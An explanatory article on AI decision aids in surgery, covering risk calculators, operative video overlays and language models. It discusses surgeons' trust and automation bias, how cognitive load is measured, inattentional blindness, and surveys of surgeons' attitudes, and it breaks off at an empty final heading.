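# Trust, Interpretability and the Surgeon's Final Authority When AI Assists Surgical Decisions

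## What surgical decision aids do and what the main terms mean

Surgeons must decide whether to operate, how soon, which procedure to use, where to cut, and how closely to watch the patient afterwards. A *decision aid* is software that informs or recommends such a choice but does not carry it out. Some aids are simple scores that add up a few measurements. Many newer ones use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from past cases instead of following rules that a person wrote.

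The definition excludes much modern surgical equipment. Some powered staplers adjust their own compression to the thickness of the bowel, and an experimental robot has joined pig intestine on its own. In *Balancing Ethics and Innovation*, De Simone, Deeken and Catena (2025) place such machines at higher levels of autonomy than tools that only supply information. A decision aid leaves the action to a person, nearly always the surgeon, who holds *final authority*, the power and duty to accept, change or reject the advice.

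### Three kinds of aid

Surgeons use a risk calculator before an operation. They enter facts about the patient, such as age, blood results and existing illnesses, and get a probability, typically of death or of a particular complication within 30 days. POTTER, a smartphone calculator for emergency surgery, is the best-known AI example. The surgeon may use the probability to decide whether to operate, to discuss the risks with the family, or to book an intensive care bed. Errors in the inputs carry through to the estimate. The National Emergency Laparotomy Audit (2025), which tracks emergency bowel surgery in England and Wales, uses a statistical score with 13 inputs, one of them a grade for the patient's general fitness. The audit team warns that a wrong grade distorts the estimated risk of death, so a patient may get the wrong level of care.

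During an operation, the aid is more likely to be an *overlay*, which is colour or outlines that an AI system draws on the live operating video. In keyhole surgery the surgeon already works from a screen, so the video is already available. *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy* describes one set-up for stomach operations. The camera's signal runs through a recording unit to a laptop, where software outlines organs and instruments in colour, and an extra monitor shows the result. Users can switch off some of the outlines when the picture gets cluttered.

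Many of these systems are designed for gallbladder removal, because its worst common accident, bile duct injury, usually starts with a visual mistake. Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, cite an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries that traced 97% of them mainly to a visual illusion. Typically the surgeon mistook the main bile duct for the small duct that leads to the gallbladder, and cut it. At Keio University in Tokyo, Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, built a coloured overlay that marks an "alert zone" around the tissue to avoid and the gallbladder surface that the surgeon should stay close to. The surgeon sees the overlay during the operation and has only moments to decide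 where to cut next.

The newest kind of aid is the large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Large Language Models in Surgery* defines it as a neural network that learns statistical patterns from very large bodies of text and uses them to interpret questions and write human-like answers. The input may be a one-line question or a patient's whole record, and the output is prose. Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, think a good system could point a clinician to an overlooked reason not to operate, or explain why an average risk figure fits a given patient badly. They also worry that fluent writing can make a hard case look settled. They cite a small simulation in which researchers gave a model the relevant guideline and asked it about antibiotics to prevent infection after surgery.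 In two of twenty invented cases, the answers carried clinically significant risks, including a failure to repeat a dose. Twenty cases are far too few to give an error rate, but they show that supplying the right guideline did not guarantee a right answer, and the prescriber would have had to catch any mistakes.

### What sets emergency surgery apart

Planned surgery allows time for tests, second opinions and a choice of surgeon. De Simone (2026), a review of AI in emergency and trauma surgery for the ARIES project, describes surgeons there deciding under time pressure and with incomplete information, for patients who differ widely and in hospitals with different resources. The audit from England and Wales gives figures for some of these conditions, based on 23,560 patients admitted between April 2023 and April 2024.

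Diagnosis often stays uncertain until the surgeon looks inside. Teams judged from scans and clinical signs that 70.1% of the patients had a condition in the most urgent category, but the share was 37.6% based on what surgeons then found. An aid that takes the suspected diagnosis as an input would often have relied on a doubtful one.

Records also have gaps. About a quarter of patients aged 65 or over had no formal frailty assessment before surgery, and their mortality was 11.2%, more than double that of patients assessed as not frail. Software that assumed unassessed patients were not frail would underestimate their risk of death.

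The median patient waited almost 22 hours between reaching hospital and reaching the operating theatre, and only 8.4% of those with the most urgent suspected conditions got there within the six-hour target, so there are often hours in which somebody could consult a calculator before surgery. Time is shorter when decisions are actually made. *Artificial intelligence in surgery* (De Simone, Chouillard and colleagues, 2022) notes that surgeons then have to weigh the patient and all the clinical information quickly and often under stress. They have even less time once the operation has begun.

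In England and Wales in 2023–24, a consultant surgeon, the most senior grade in Britain, was in theatre for 96.4% of high-risk patients. Consultants have in the past been present less often out of hours, but the common picture of a trainee operating alone at night is now largely out of date there. The figure does not cover assessments before theatre. A consultant may also lack experience with the problem at hand. *Safe emergency general surgery* (Javanmard-Emamghissi, 2024) reported a census of 177 hospital sites in the UK and Ireland. At most of them, a single on-call consultant took whatever emergencies arrived, and at 73% that included children. Some of these consultants were breast, vascular or endocrine surgeons. Nearly every site could do a CT scan at any hour, but only 10% had round-the-clock ultrasound.

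### Trust, reliance and the errors that follow

*Trust* is a surgeon's belief that an aid will help in a situation where it could be wrong. *Reliance* is acting on the aid's advice, whether or not the surgeon believes it. A surgeon can have one without the other. Suppose a calculator puts an elderly patient's risk of death above the level at which hospital policy requires intensive care. A surgeon who thinks the number is nonsense may book the bed anyway, which is reliance without trust. Another surgeon may trust an overlay but ignore it in an easy gallbladder operation because the anatomy is plain to see.

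Ideally, a surgeon has *calibrated trust* in an aid, which rises and falls with how reliable the aid is for the case at hand. For example, the POTTER calculator is less accurate in very old patients, so a surgeon with calibrated trust would rely on it less for a patient of 90. Trusting or distrusting an aid equally in every case is not calibrated, even if the aid is right most of the time.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's advice over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. It leads to two kinds of mistake, which the 2025 perspective by De Simone and colleagues illustrates with hypothetical cases. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice. In one case, a calculator underestimates a patient's risk, the surgeon joins the bowel ends together, and the join fails, when a safer operation would have avoided a join. An *omission error* is failing to act because the aid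 gave no warning. In another case, software that reads a fluorescent dye to assess blood flow in the bowel misses a stretch with too little, and the surgeon makes a join there that leaks. The opposite fault is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting an aid's advice when it is right, as when a surgeon dismisses a correct high-risk estimate and sends the patient to an ordinary ward.

To measure how often such things happen, researchers need to know what the surgeon would have done without the aid. Barone and colleagues therefore propose counting decisions instead of asking clinicians how much they trust a system. They define overreliance as starting with an acceptable plan, accepting inappropriate advice and ending with an unacceptable plan. Underreliance means starting with an unacceptable plan, not accepting a correction the system offers and not finding another acceptable plan. They classify cases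 where the clinician and model are both wrong separately, because an unchanged decision cannot show that the advice caused the error. Nobody has yet tested these proposed definitions in practice, but they show that an acceptance rate alone reveals little about whether clinicians rely on advice appropriately.

### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

Many AI models are opaque because they turn inputs into an output through so many small calculations that no one can follow them. Writers on surgical AI often use "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably for any remedy to this opacity, although there are two quite different remedies.

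An *interpretable model* is one whose own steps a person can follow. A short decision tree is the usual example. It might split patients by whether they are over 75, then by whether they are in septic shock, then by whether their kidneys are failing, and give a risk at the end of each path. A surgeon can trace a patient's path and see, for instance, that the tree did not take into account the advanced cancer recorded in the patient's notes.

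A *post hoc explanation* is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. De Simone describes a model, built from the records of 1,797 patients, that distinguishes perforated from unperforated appendicitis. Its developers paired it with SHAP, a method that assigns each input a contribution to the prediction. The main contributors included C-reactive protein (a blood marker of inflammation) and bilirubin. A surgeon would recognise these as sensible inputs, but a plausible list can accompany a wrong answer. The list is also a summary, and does not let the surgeon retrace the model's calculation.

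### The case for aids, and where it strains

*Cognitive load* is the demand a task makes on a person's limited attention and working memory. Lowering it is a large part of the appeal of decision aids. De Simone and colleagues summarise the role of calculators such as POTTER by saying that surgeons keep full control, the tool reduces cognitive load, and trust and interpretability are key. The reasoning is that an aid takes some of the mental work off the surgeon, that surgeons will come to trust it if they can see how it reaches its output, and that the surgeon, who makes the final decision, will catch any wrong output.

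Each of these claims is reasonable, but they are in tension because an aid saves effort partly by sparing the surgeon a check. A surgeon who leaves the risk estimate to a calculator has no estimate of their own to compare it with, so they may not notice if the figure is odd. The surgeon could make a full assessment anyway and read the advice as well, but that adds work. Barone and colleagues discuss a trial from outside surgery that gives a sense of this trade-off. Ninety-two physicians worked through written cases about managing patients, and those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. It is unclear from the trial whether the extra time went into useful thought or into checking the model's text.

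Interpretability has the same problem, because following a model's steps takes the attention that the aid was supposed to save. If surgeons come to trust a readable model, they may stop following its steps. De Simone also warns that surgeons may misread an output when the explanation oversimplifies or overstates the model's certainty.

In an emergency, surgeons are short of time and information and may be working outside their specialty. Decision aids could help them most in these conditions, but this is also when they are least able to recognise bad advice.

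### How far use has come

For emergency surgery, the ARIES review gives the broadest picture of adoption, though as a scoping review it maps the literature without grading the quality of the studies. De Simone found many tools with good results on past cases. Models that look for bowel obstruction on plain X-rays reached an area under the curve of up to 0.97 (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect), and another model read trauma ultrasound scans with over 97% accuracy. Routine use was rare, and no robust evidence showed that the diagnostic tools had improved patients' outcomes or sped up diagnosis. Even POTTER, which is available on a phone, was not widely used in ordinary practice. The reasons included tools that did not connect to electronic records and clinicians who had little training in how to read the predictions. In England and Wales, 81.3% of emergency laparotomy patients had a formal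 risk assessment before surgery, so a reluctance to use numbers at all is unlikely to be the explanation there.

The review appeared in February 2026, but its literature search stopped at the end of March 2024, and overlays in particular have developed since then. Cosma and colleagues searched up to mid-August 2026 and examined 39 reports on gallbladder systems. Twenty-four described systems tested only on recorded material or on data from the developers' own source. Eight described systems that had passed tests on later cases or other hospitals' data, six showed that a system could run during real operations, and one followed a system after deployment. None showed fewer bile duct injuries or any other benefit to patients. Regulators are still authorising products. Eydis (2026), in *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform*, reported that the US Food and Drug Administration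 had authorised a system for keyhole joint surgery that builds a 3D model from the patient's scans and lays it over the live video. Authorisation allows the system to be sold but does not show how widely surgeons will use it.

Language models have spread faster, mostly for paperwork. In *Artificial intelligence and chatbots in general surgery*, Lünse, Wisotzky and colleagues (2026) surveyed surgeons at university hospitals in Germany, Austria and Switzerland in mid-2025. Of the 323 who completed the survey, 62.8% had used chatbots, most commonly for scientific writing. Fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, so enthusiasts are probably over-represented. In *Current practices and perceptions of ChatGPT in gynecologic oncology*, only 17.1% of participants had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions or to prepare for the meetings where specialists agree on cancer treatment.

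A few hospitals have built language models into care around the time of surgery. Barone and colleagues describe a randomised trial called PEACH, which compared physicians' documentation with and without a model's help across 272 patient encounters. The help did not significantly reduce the overall time physicians spent on documentation. They also describe a tool inside the electronic record that helps decide which surgical patients need joint care from other physicians, which ran on 6,193 cases. Physicians gave feedback on only 17% of cases, and among those the tool had identified 94% of the patients they thought needed joint care.

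## How an aid changes the surgeon's mental workload

The PEACH trial measured how long physicians spent on documentation. Time is a poor guide to mental effort, because two surgeons can take the same time to reach a decision that only one of them finds hard. Testing the claim that decision aids lighten the surgeon's mental work therefore requires some idea of what makes work effortful and a way to measure that effort.

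*Cognitive load theory* is based on the limits of working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. Schütz, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of intraoperative optical coherence tomography on cognitive load*, put its capacity at about seven items, or two or three if the person must handle interacting items together. Without rehearsal, the contents fade after about 20 seconds, according to Agarwal, Ang and Wong (2026) in *Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics in Robotic Surgery*. The theory divides the load on working memory into three types. *Intrinsic load* comes from the difficulty of the task, such as freeing a gallbladder buried in scar tissue. *Extraneous load* comes from the way information reaches the surgeon, such as a blood result that takes four clicks to find. *Germane load* is the effort that goes into learning.

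Practice makes routine sequences automatic, so the same operation takes less attention from a consultant than from a trainee. Agarwal and colleagues associate up to a third of surgical errors with excessive workload and fatigue, but also report errors when workload is too low and attention wanders. The aim of an aid is therefore to remove only effort that does not help the patient, which is harder than reducing effort overall.

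### Where an aid could save effort

Before an emergency operation, much of the work is finding the few facts that matter in a long record. Agarwal and colleagues expect AI to take on some of this by analysing electronic records and returning a risk prediction or a suggested treatment. That would cut extraneous load, provided the surgeon does not search the record again for what the software left out.

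Working memory can handle only two or three interacting elements, so a surgeon cannot mentally combine the 13 inputs of the emergency laparotomy audit's risk score. Without a calculator, the surgeon attends to a few of them and forms an impression. A calculator reduces the task to entering the values and judging a single figure. It is not known whether this makes real decisions easier or quicker. De Simone found no prospective study of how the POTTER calculator affects the time surgeons take to decide.

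Overlays could reduce the work of finding structures. *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy* describes a patient whose stomach had once perforated, leaving dense scar tissue near the spleen. The edge of the colon was indistinct on the ordinary monitor. The software coloured it in, and the surgeon divided the tissue beside it without burning the bowel. This is a single case chosen by the developers. Firmer evidence that marks on a screen can lower workload comes from marks drawn by a teacher, not by AI. *Augmented Reality in Surgical Training* reports an experiment on basic keyhole tasks in which trainees rated their workload at 50 out of 100 when the teaching included drawing on the video, against 56 with spoken instruction. This result may not apply to AI overlays, because surgeons have more reason to doubt software than trainees have to doubt a teacher's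 drawing.

An aid can also prompt the next step, so the surgeon does not have to keep the whole sequence in mind while dealing with interruptions. A related idea in robotic surgery is the "virtual fixture", a software boundary that keeps the instruments on a safe path. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the fixture relieves working memory because the surgeon no longer has to track the boundary.

### Where an aid adds effort

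Alerts are the most familiar way an aid can add to mental workload. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies, nearly all from outside surgery. In one study, 40 clinicians and nurses in a children's emergency department had an average workload score of 43, which rose to 57 after they began using software that warned of sepsis. They still rated their trust in the software at 3.8 out of 5. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the department may have contributed to the rise.

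An overlay can flicker when the software finds a structure in some frames of video and misses it in others. The outline vanishes and returns although the tissue hasn't moved, and movement on a screen draws the eye. The gastrectomy software, which analyses each frame in about 32 milliseconds, found about 74% of the labelled areas of pancreas and 60% of the omentum (the fatty apron that hangs from the stomach) on recordings from outside hospitals. Its developers suggest letting the model use information from neighbouring frames. None of the surgeons who used the system in theatre complained of distraction.

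A second display gives the surgeon another source to reconcile with the first. *Visual marker-based augmented reality for intraoperative ultrasound in minimally invasive surgery* used eye-tracking glasses to record where surgeons looked when the camera picture was on one monitor and an ultrasound image was on another. Their gaze was scattered across the two. They also had to match locations between the two images, which uses the same working memory they need for the operation.

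An aid also adds *verification burden*, which is Gong and colleagues' term for the continuous effort of comparing AI output with one's own judgement. They cite a study of 91 prostate scans in which radiologists took 23.1 minutes per case with detection software and 15.7 without it, though their workload scores did not change significantly. Checking could plausibly explain the extra time, but none of the 21 studies measured verification burden directly. Clinicians can reduce the burden by checking less, which is one way automation bias leads to errors.

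### How researchers measure load

Most of these scores come from the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire from 1988. After a task, people rate six items from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), effort, frustration and performance. A high rating for performance means the person thinks they did badly, so a higher number means more load on every item. In the original method, the person then picks, from each of the 15 possible pairs of items, the one that mattered more to the workload. An item's weight is the number of times the person picks it, from 0 to 5.

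Suppose a surgeon fills in the form after an emergency bowel operation:

| Item | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Temporal demand | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Effort | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 270 | 15 | 840 |

The weighted score is 840/15 = 56, higher than the plain average of the six ratings, 270/6 = 45, because this surgeon gave the most weight to mental demand and time pressure, which also had the highest ratings. *The Impact of Electronic Health Records on Family Physicians* notes that the weighted method has become less popular because it takes longer, and many researchers now report the plain average. The same ratings can therefore produce scores 11 points apart, which is more than some of the differences that studies attribute to an aid.

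*A scoping review of cognitive load assessment tools* (Simmons, Lendrum and colleagues, 2025) found that 17 of 49 studies of clinicians performing procedures used the NASA-TLX, more than used any other questionnaire. Eight used a surgical version, the SURG-TLX, which keeps the three kinds of demand but replaces effort, frustration and performance with task complexity, situational stress and distractions. For the distractions item, surgeons rate how distracting the operating environment was, so it would be useful for judging an overlay.

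Both questionnaires rely on memory and give one figure for the whole operation, so a few frightening minutes may not show in the score if the rest was calm. Physical measurements can follow workload from moment to moment, but they are hard to interpret. Eye trackers record pupil size, which tends to grow with mental effort, and blinking, which is less consistent. Schütz and colleagues cite research in which people blinked more under heavy workload but less during tasks that required close looking. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through the scalp and responds almost instantly to changes in demand. However, Agarwal and colleagues report that the more complex headsets can be uncomfortable and distracting, and that connections sometimes fail. Some researchers instead measure how quickly surgeons respond to a buzz or tone while they work, reasoning that a slow reaction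 means they have little attention to spare. All six studies of this kind in the review by Simmons and colleagues took place in simulation.

The methods can also give conflicting results. Agarwal and colleagues describe a comparison of robotic and keyhole surgery in which the NASA-TLX showed no difference in fatigue, while heart-rate measurements showed less fatigue with the robot.

### Why one low score proves little

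*Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy* describes a test of the gastrectomy overlay in 15 consecutive operations. The chief surgeon completed the NASA-TLX after each one, and the mean unweighted score was 26.72, which is low. The paper concludes that the system "did not substantially increase cognitive burden", but the study collected no scores without the overlay for comparison. If those would have averaged 20, the overlay added to the surgeon's workload, and if they would have averaged 35, it reduced it.

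Surgeons have reported similar scores without AI advice. In *First use of augmented reality headset in minimally invasive general surgery* (Broderick, Spurzem and colleagues, 2025), surgeons wore a headset as their monitor for 41 operations, and the mean score was 22.3 on the weighted version. *Early applications of apple vision pro in clinical medicine and medical education* reports a SURG-TLX score of 22.24 for a series of 40 spine operations with the same headset. The operations and scoring methods differ, so these figures do not show that a headset is less taxing than an overlay. Surgeons may simply report scores in the twenties after a routine operation that went well.

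The gastrectomy team also says that occasional wrong labels did no harm because surgeons kept making their own visual assessment and used the overlay as extra confirmation. That is reassuring about safety, but it means the surgeons checked the overlay on top of their usual visual work, so a large saving in effort seems unlikely. Since users can switch the outlines off, a fair test would be relatively easy to run. The same surgeons could operate with and without the outlines, in random order.

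### Comparisons of assisted and unassisted work

In *Reduced workload demand with handheld robotic‐assisted revision knee arthroplasty*, Porteous, Murray and colleagues (2026) compared operations using a handheld robotic system with operations using ordinary instruments. They collected 212 questionnaires from surgeons and theatre staff after 100 operations to replace a worn or failed artificial knee, 61 with the robot and 39 without it. Each item was scored from −10 to +10, so the scores do not translate into the usual 0 to 100. Lead surgeons' median rating for mental demand was 2 with the robot and 5 without it, and their median rating for physical demand was 0 with the robot and 6 without it.

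The surgeons chose which method to use and tended to keep the hardest cases for manual instruments. The most complex category accounted for 30.9% of the questionnaires in the manual group and 11.9% in the robotic group. Harder operations are more tiring whatever the equipment, so some of the difference in workload probably comes from differences between the patients. Porteous and colleagues suggest that surgeons may avoid the robot in very complex cases to spare themselves the load of managing it. One author works for the robot's manufacturer.

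Robotic assistance also differs from advice, which gives the surgeon one more thing to judge. This robotic system maps the joint in three dimensions, gives feedback on its balance and assists with the physical work, so the surgeon may have less to do. The largest drop was in physical demand, which a risk calculator or an overlay would hardly affect.

The two randomised comparisons of decision aids that Gong and colleagues found took place in simulations at children's hospitals. In Australia, 44 doctors and nurses made decisions about massive transfusion, the rapid replacement of lost blood, with an electronic aid and with paper. The average NASA-TLX score was 57.1 with the aid and 64.5 with paper. In the United States, 32 doctors used an aid called PedsGuide and rated mental demand at 6.34 on average with it and 11.8 without it. Both are good evidence that a decision aid can reduce load,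 at least for the length of a simulated case. Neither tested advice to a surgeon about whether or how to operate, nor did any of the other 19 studies in their review, which covered research up to January 2026.

*AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* reports that mental health clinicians rated their workload at 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 6 when an AI tool supported an assessment, and at 3.9 with the usual referral information. They found assessments with the tool less mentally demanding and less hurried, but did not report working significantly less hard.

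These few studies suggest that an aid is more likely to reduce workload when it replaces an existing tool or step than when it adds one. The transfusion aid and the mental health tool replaced something clumsier, a paper protocol or a standard referral. The sepsis warnings and the prostate software were added to work that clinicians were already doing, and neither lowered workload. If the pattern holds in surgery, a calculator that replaces a paper score is more likely to save effort than an overlay on a video that the surgeon must watch closely anyway.

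### What surgeons miss while they watch a display

A display can also change what a surgeon notices. *Inattentional blindness* is the failure to see something unexpected but fully visible while concentrating on something else. In the best-known demonstration, about half the people counting basketball passes in a video fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. In *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) found four experiments on this effect in surgery with augmented reality, which displays computer images over a real view. The experiments tested guidance displays rather than AI recommendations, but an AI overlay puts similar outlines over the surgeon's view.

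In one experiment, 32 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees steered a camera to a target inside a model cadaver. Fifteen saw the contours of hidden structures drawn over the picture, and 17 saw the ordinary view. The experimenters had left a screw in the model and displaced the optic nerve into the sinus, where an operation could damage it. The group with the contours steered more accurately, but only one of them noticed either problem, and that person saw only the screw. In the group with the ordinary view, 12 noticed at least one.

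The same researchers then compared contours overlaid on the picture with the same guidance on a second monitor. Eight of 25 people noticed the screw with the overlay and 15 of 25 with the separate monitor, but almost nobody in either group noticed the nerve. In another experiment, medical students and junior doctors looked for a bulging artery in a model head. Nine of the ten without guidance noticed a stray surgical clip, compared with two to four out of ten in each of the four groups with guidance, including one that had it on a separate screen. Moving guidance off the operating view may therefore help less than it seems.

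The fourth experiment suggests that mental workload causes people to miss things. Surgeons and surgical residents watched a video of an operation with a solid overlay, a wireframe overlay or none, and the overlay made no real difference to what they noticed. They noticed less when they had a second task. Of the 39 who had to count instrument movements, 3 noticed a swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 16 of the 34 who only watched. These participants did not have to handle any equipment, and the experimenters suggest that in the earlier studies the effort of managing the guidance had used up people's attention more than the image itself had.

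Hults and colleagues are cautious about all four studies. Three of them used two unexpected objects, and someone who has spotted one may start looking for others. Some reports do not make clear which answers counted as noticing, and the groups were small. The difference between 12 of 17 and 1 of 15 is still too large to be explained by wording.

*Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery* suggests placing guidance beside the surgeon's view rather than over it, because an overlay can distract from real events even when it lines up perfectly with the anatomy. But the surgeon then has to look back and forth and match the two pictures mentally.

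### Load and accuracy can move in opposite directions

The experiment by Schütz and colleagues shows that this matching can add to workload and still improve performance. Seventeen volunteers, most of them new to eye surgery, used a virtual-reality simulator to guide an instrument to tiny targets just above the retina, with a microscope view alone and again with cross-sectional scans of the eye displayed beside it. The scans raised the average NASA-TLX workload score from 47 to 62 and the time per attempt from 29 to 50 seconds. At first, users also let the tip stray below the target for longer with the scans, which in a patient would risk injuring the retina. But they improved faster with the scans, and by the end they controlled depth better than with the microscope alone, a benefit the workload scores did not capture.

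The prostate software likewise improved diagnosis without reducing mental workload. In the cadaver experiment, participants steered better but noticed less, so accuracy has to be measured on more than the task the display supports. A low workload score can also be a bad sign, because a surgeon who accepts wrong advice without checking it would report a low workload too.

Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on workload as very low for decision support and imaging AI, and as moderate only for software that writes up consultations, which does not advise the clinician. Agarwal and colleagues report that the link between surgeons' workload and their patients' complications is essentially undocumented. Some decision aids have made clinicians' work feel easier in simulations, but this has yet to be shown for surgeons taking AI advice about an operation.

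## How surgeons come to trust or distrust an aid

How closely a surgeon checks an aid depends partly on trust. Much of the research on trust in machines comes from aviation, shipping and factories. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews this research and begins with examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

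Lee and See treat trust as an attitude shaped by people's beliefs about a system. That attitude shapes what people intend to do, and the intention leads to reliance. But someone may trust a system and still not use it, because they have no time to switch it on or find that using it takes more effort than it saves. A hospital therefore cannot tell from usage figures alone how much its surgeons trust an aid.

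### What the aid does, how it works and what it is for

Lee and See sort the information people base their trust on into three kinds. *Performance* is what the system does and how reliably it does it. *Process* is how the system works and whether its method suits the situation. *Purpose* is why the designers built it and whether people are using it as intended.

One surgeon's cases are too few to show reliably whether a new risk calculator for emergency bowel surgery is accurate. Suppose the calculator gives each of 50 patients a 5% risk of death when the true risk is 10%. On average, five will die instead of the expected two or three. But about a quarter of the time, three or fewer will die by chance, and the calculator will seem accurate. An overlay is easier to judge, because the surgeon can often see at once that it has coloured the wrong tissue.

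To judge the calculator's process, the surgeon would want to know which inputs it uses and how it handles missing ones. Purpose matters because a model built to predict death after surgery does not estimate what would happen without an operation, which a surgeon needs to know when choosing between operating and waiting.

People also infer one kind of information from another. A surgeon who sees sensible inputs may assume the predictions are good, and one who has seen several good predictions may assume the method is sound. Either assumption can be wrong. Lee and See report that trust can be stable when it has several bases and fragile when it has only one, and that it weakens when what people observe contradicts what they inferred.

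They also split calibrated trust into parts. *Resolution* is how much a person's trust changes when the system's capability changes. *Specificity* is whether the person trusts each function separately and adjusts that trust as conditions change. The gastrectomy overlay was better at finding the pancreas than the omentum, so a surgeon with specific trust would trust its outline of the pancreas more than its outline of the omentum. If smoke in the abdomen made the software less accurate, the same surgeon would trust both outlines less until the view cleared.

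### Disposition, situation and experience

People given the same information about a system trust it to different degrees. Hoff and Bashir's review *Trust in automation* (2015) analysed 127 studies of people working with automated systems and divided this variation into three layers. *Dispositional trust* is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which reflects personality and culture. *Situational trust* depends on the task, the risks and the user's workload at the time. *Learned trust* comes from what the person already knows about the system and from using it.

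A surgeon's disposition to trust probably matters most when the surgeon first uses an aid, since Lee and See found that general expectations matter most in ambiguous situations and less as a relationship develops. A trusting disposition does not necessarily make someone careless. In one experiment they describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. This may be because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

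Time pressure can change how a surgeon uses a calculator, even if the surgeon's trust in it stays the same. In a clinic weeks before a planned operation, the surgeon has time to question an odd figure. At night, with a patient in septic shock, the surgeon may ignore the calculator because opening it takes too long, or accept its figure because checking it would take even longer.

Learned trust starts before a surgeon first uses an aid, with published papers, a sales demonstration or a colleague's opinion. The surgeon's own cases then add to it. As good results accumulate, people tend to trust a system more and check it less, and their own experience can soon count for more than the system's reputation.

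### What surgeons say in surveys

The largest survey of emergency surgeons on this subject is now a historical record, since it ran from November 2021 to August 2022, before chatbots became widely available. Cobianchi, Piccolo and colleagues (2023), in *Surgeons' perspectives on artificial intelligence to support clinical decision-making*, collected answers from 650 surgeons in 71 countries through the World Society of Emergency Surgery. The surgeons rated 11 aids to decision-making from 1 to 5:

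| Aid to decision-making | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Training | 4.40 |
| Clinical guidelines and cases | 4.25 |
| Multidisciplinary committees and meetings | 4.19 |
| Risk scores that add up points | 3.87 |
| Machine learning and AI | 3.56 |
| Regression modelling and calculations | 3.49 |

The table leaves out five aids that scored between 3.95 and 4.10. AI had the second-lowest score, slightly above conventional statistical modelling. Its low rating may therefore reflect a preference for people and guidelines over any kind of calculation, rather than a particular dislike of AI. Opinions varied more on AI than on any other item.

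Few of the surgeons knew much about the AI they were rating. Although 69% said they were familiar with the term, only 17% described AI in surgery accurately. Another 27% gave a partly accurate description, and 55% either gave a wrong one or, more often, said they had no idea. Some confused AI with surgical robots. Cobianchi and colleagues link this lack of knowledge to mistrust, but they do not report whether the surgeons who understood AI rated it more highly. Greater knowledge could also lower trust by making surgeons aware of a model's weaknesses.

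The surgeons valued AI most for checking decisions they would make anyway (3.78), followed closely by help with complex decisions (3.73). The lowest of the five uses scored 3.51, so they did not strongly prefer any one of them. Residents were no keener on AI than their seniors. *Knowledge, attitude, and practice of artificial intelligence in emergency and trauma surgery* (De Simone, Abu-Zidan and colleagues, 2022), which reports an earlier survey by the same society, also found no significant difference in expectations between grades. Respondents who considered themselves quick to adopt new technology expected more from AI, whereas years of experience made no difference. This fits a general disposition towards technology better than the common assumption that younger doctors trust computers more.

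Surveys of heart and chest surgeons are more recent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) summarises an international survey with 424 complete responses and a related analysis of 412 respondents, some of whom may be the same people. In the analysis of 412, 59% expected AI to improve the results of operations and 63% expected fewer errors, but enthusiasm was highest for billing and coding, at 84%. *Heart surgeons see more potential in AI than colleagues from other fields* (Cardiovascular Business) gives further results from the survey of 424. Most surgeons expected AI to play a significant role within five years in reading images (73%) and screening patients (68%), but only 33.2% thought it very or extremely likely that AI would make accurate independent management decisions that they would rely on. The answers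 date from May and June 2024, so they too predate the current generation of models.

Current use of AI can also look more advanced than it is. *A Survey on Perspectives Toward Artificial Intelligence Among Italian Interventional Cardiologists* reports that 77.5% of 129 doctors made some use of AI, but mainly for research and education. These doctors treat the heart through catheters and are not surgeons.

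### What volunteers' answers can show

These surveys were voluntary, and people interested in AI had more reason to answer. The 2021 emergency surgery survey is an extreme case. The society invited 10,000 people and 200 replied. Of those, 86% thought AI would improve their practice, but 93% wanted to take part in future research on it, which can hardly be typical of surgeons. De Simone, Abu-Zidan and colleagues acknowledge this risk of selection bias. Cobianchi and colleagues estimate a response rate of about 70%, assuming that nearly all their respondents were among the 917 members they had invited. But they also advertised the survey on the society's website and on Twitter, and anyone could answer, so the true rate is unknown. Italians made up 39% of their sample.

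Such samples cannot show what proportion of surgeons trust AI, or whether trust has risen since 2021, because each survey asked different people different questions. They are more useful for comparing answers from the same people. If enthusiasts were over-represented in the 2021–22 survey, the gap between training and AI is probably wider among all surgeons. If only a third of interested heart and chest surgeons expect to rely on AI's independent decisions, the share among their colleagues is probably not much higher. The comparison between residents and seniors is weaker evidence, because the people who answered may have been the keen ones at every grade, which could hide a real difference.

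### What surgeons ask for before relying on a tool

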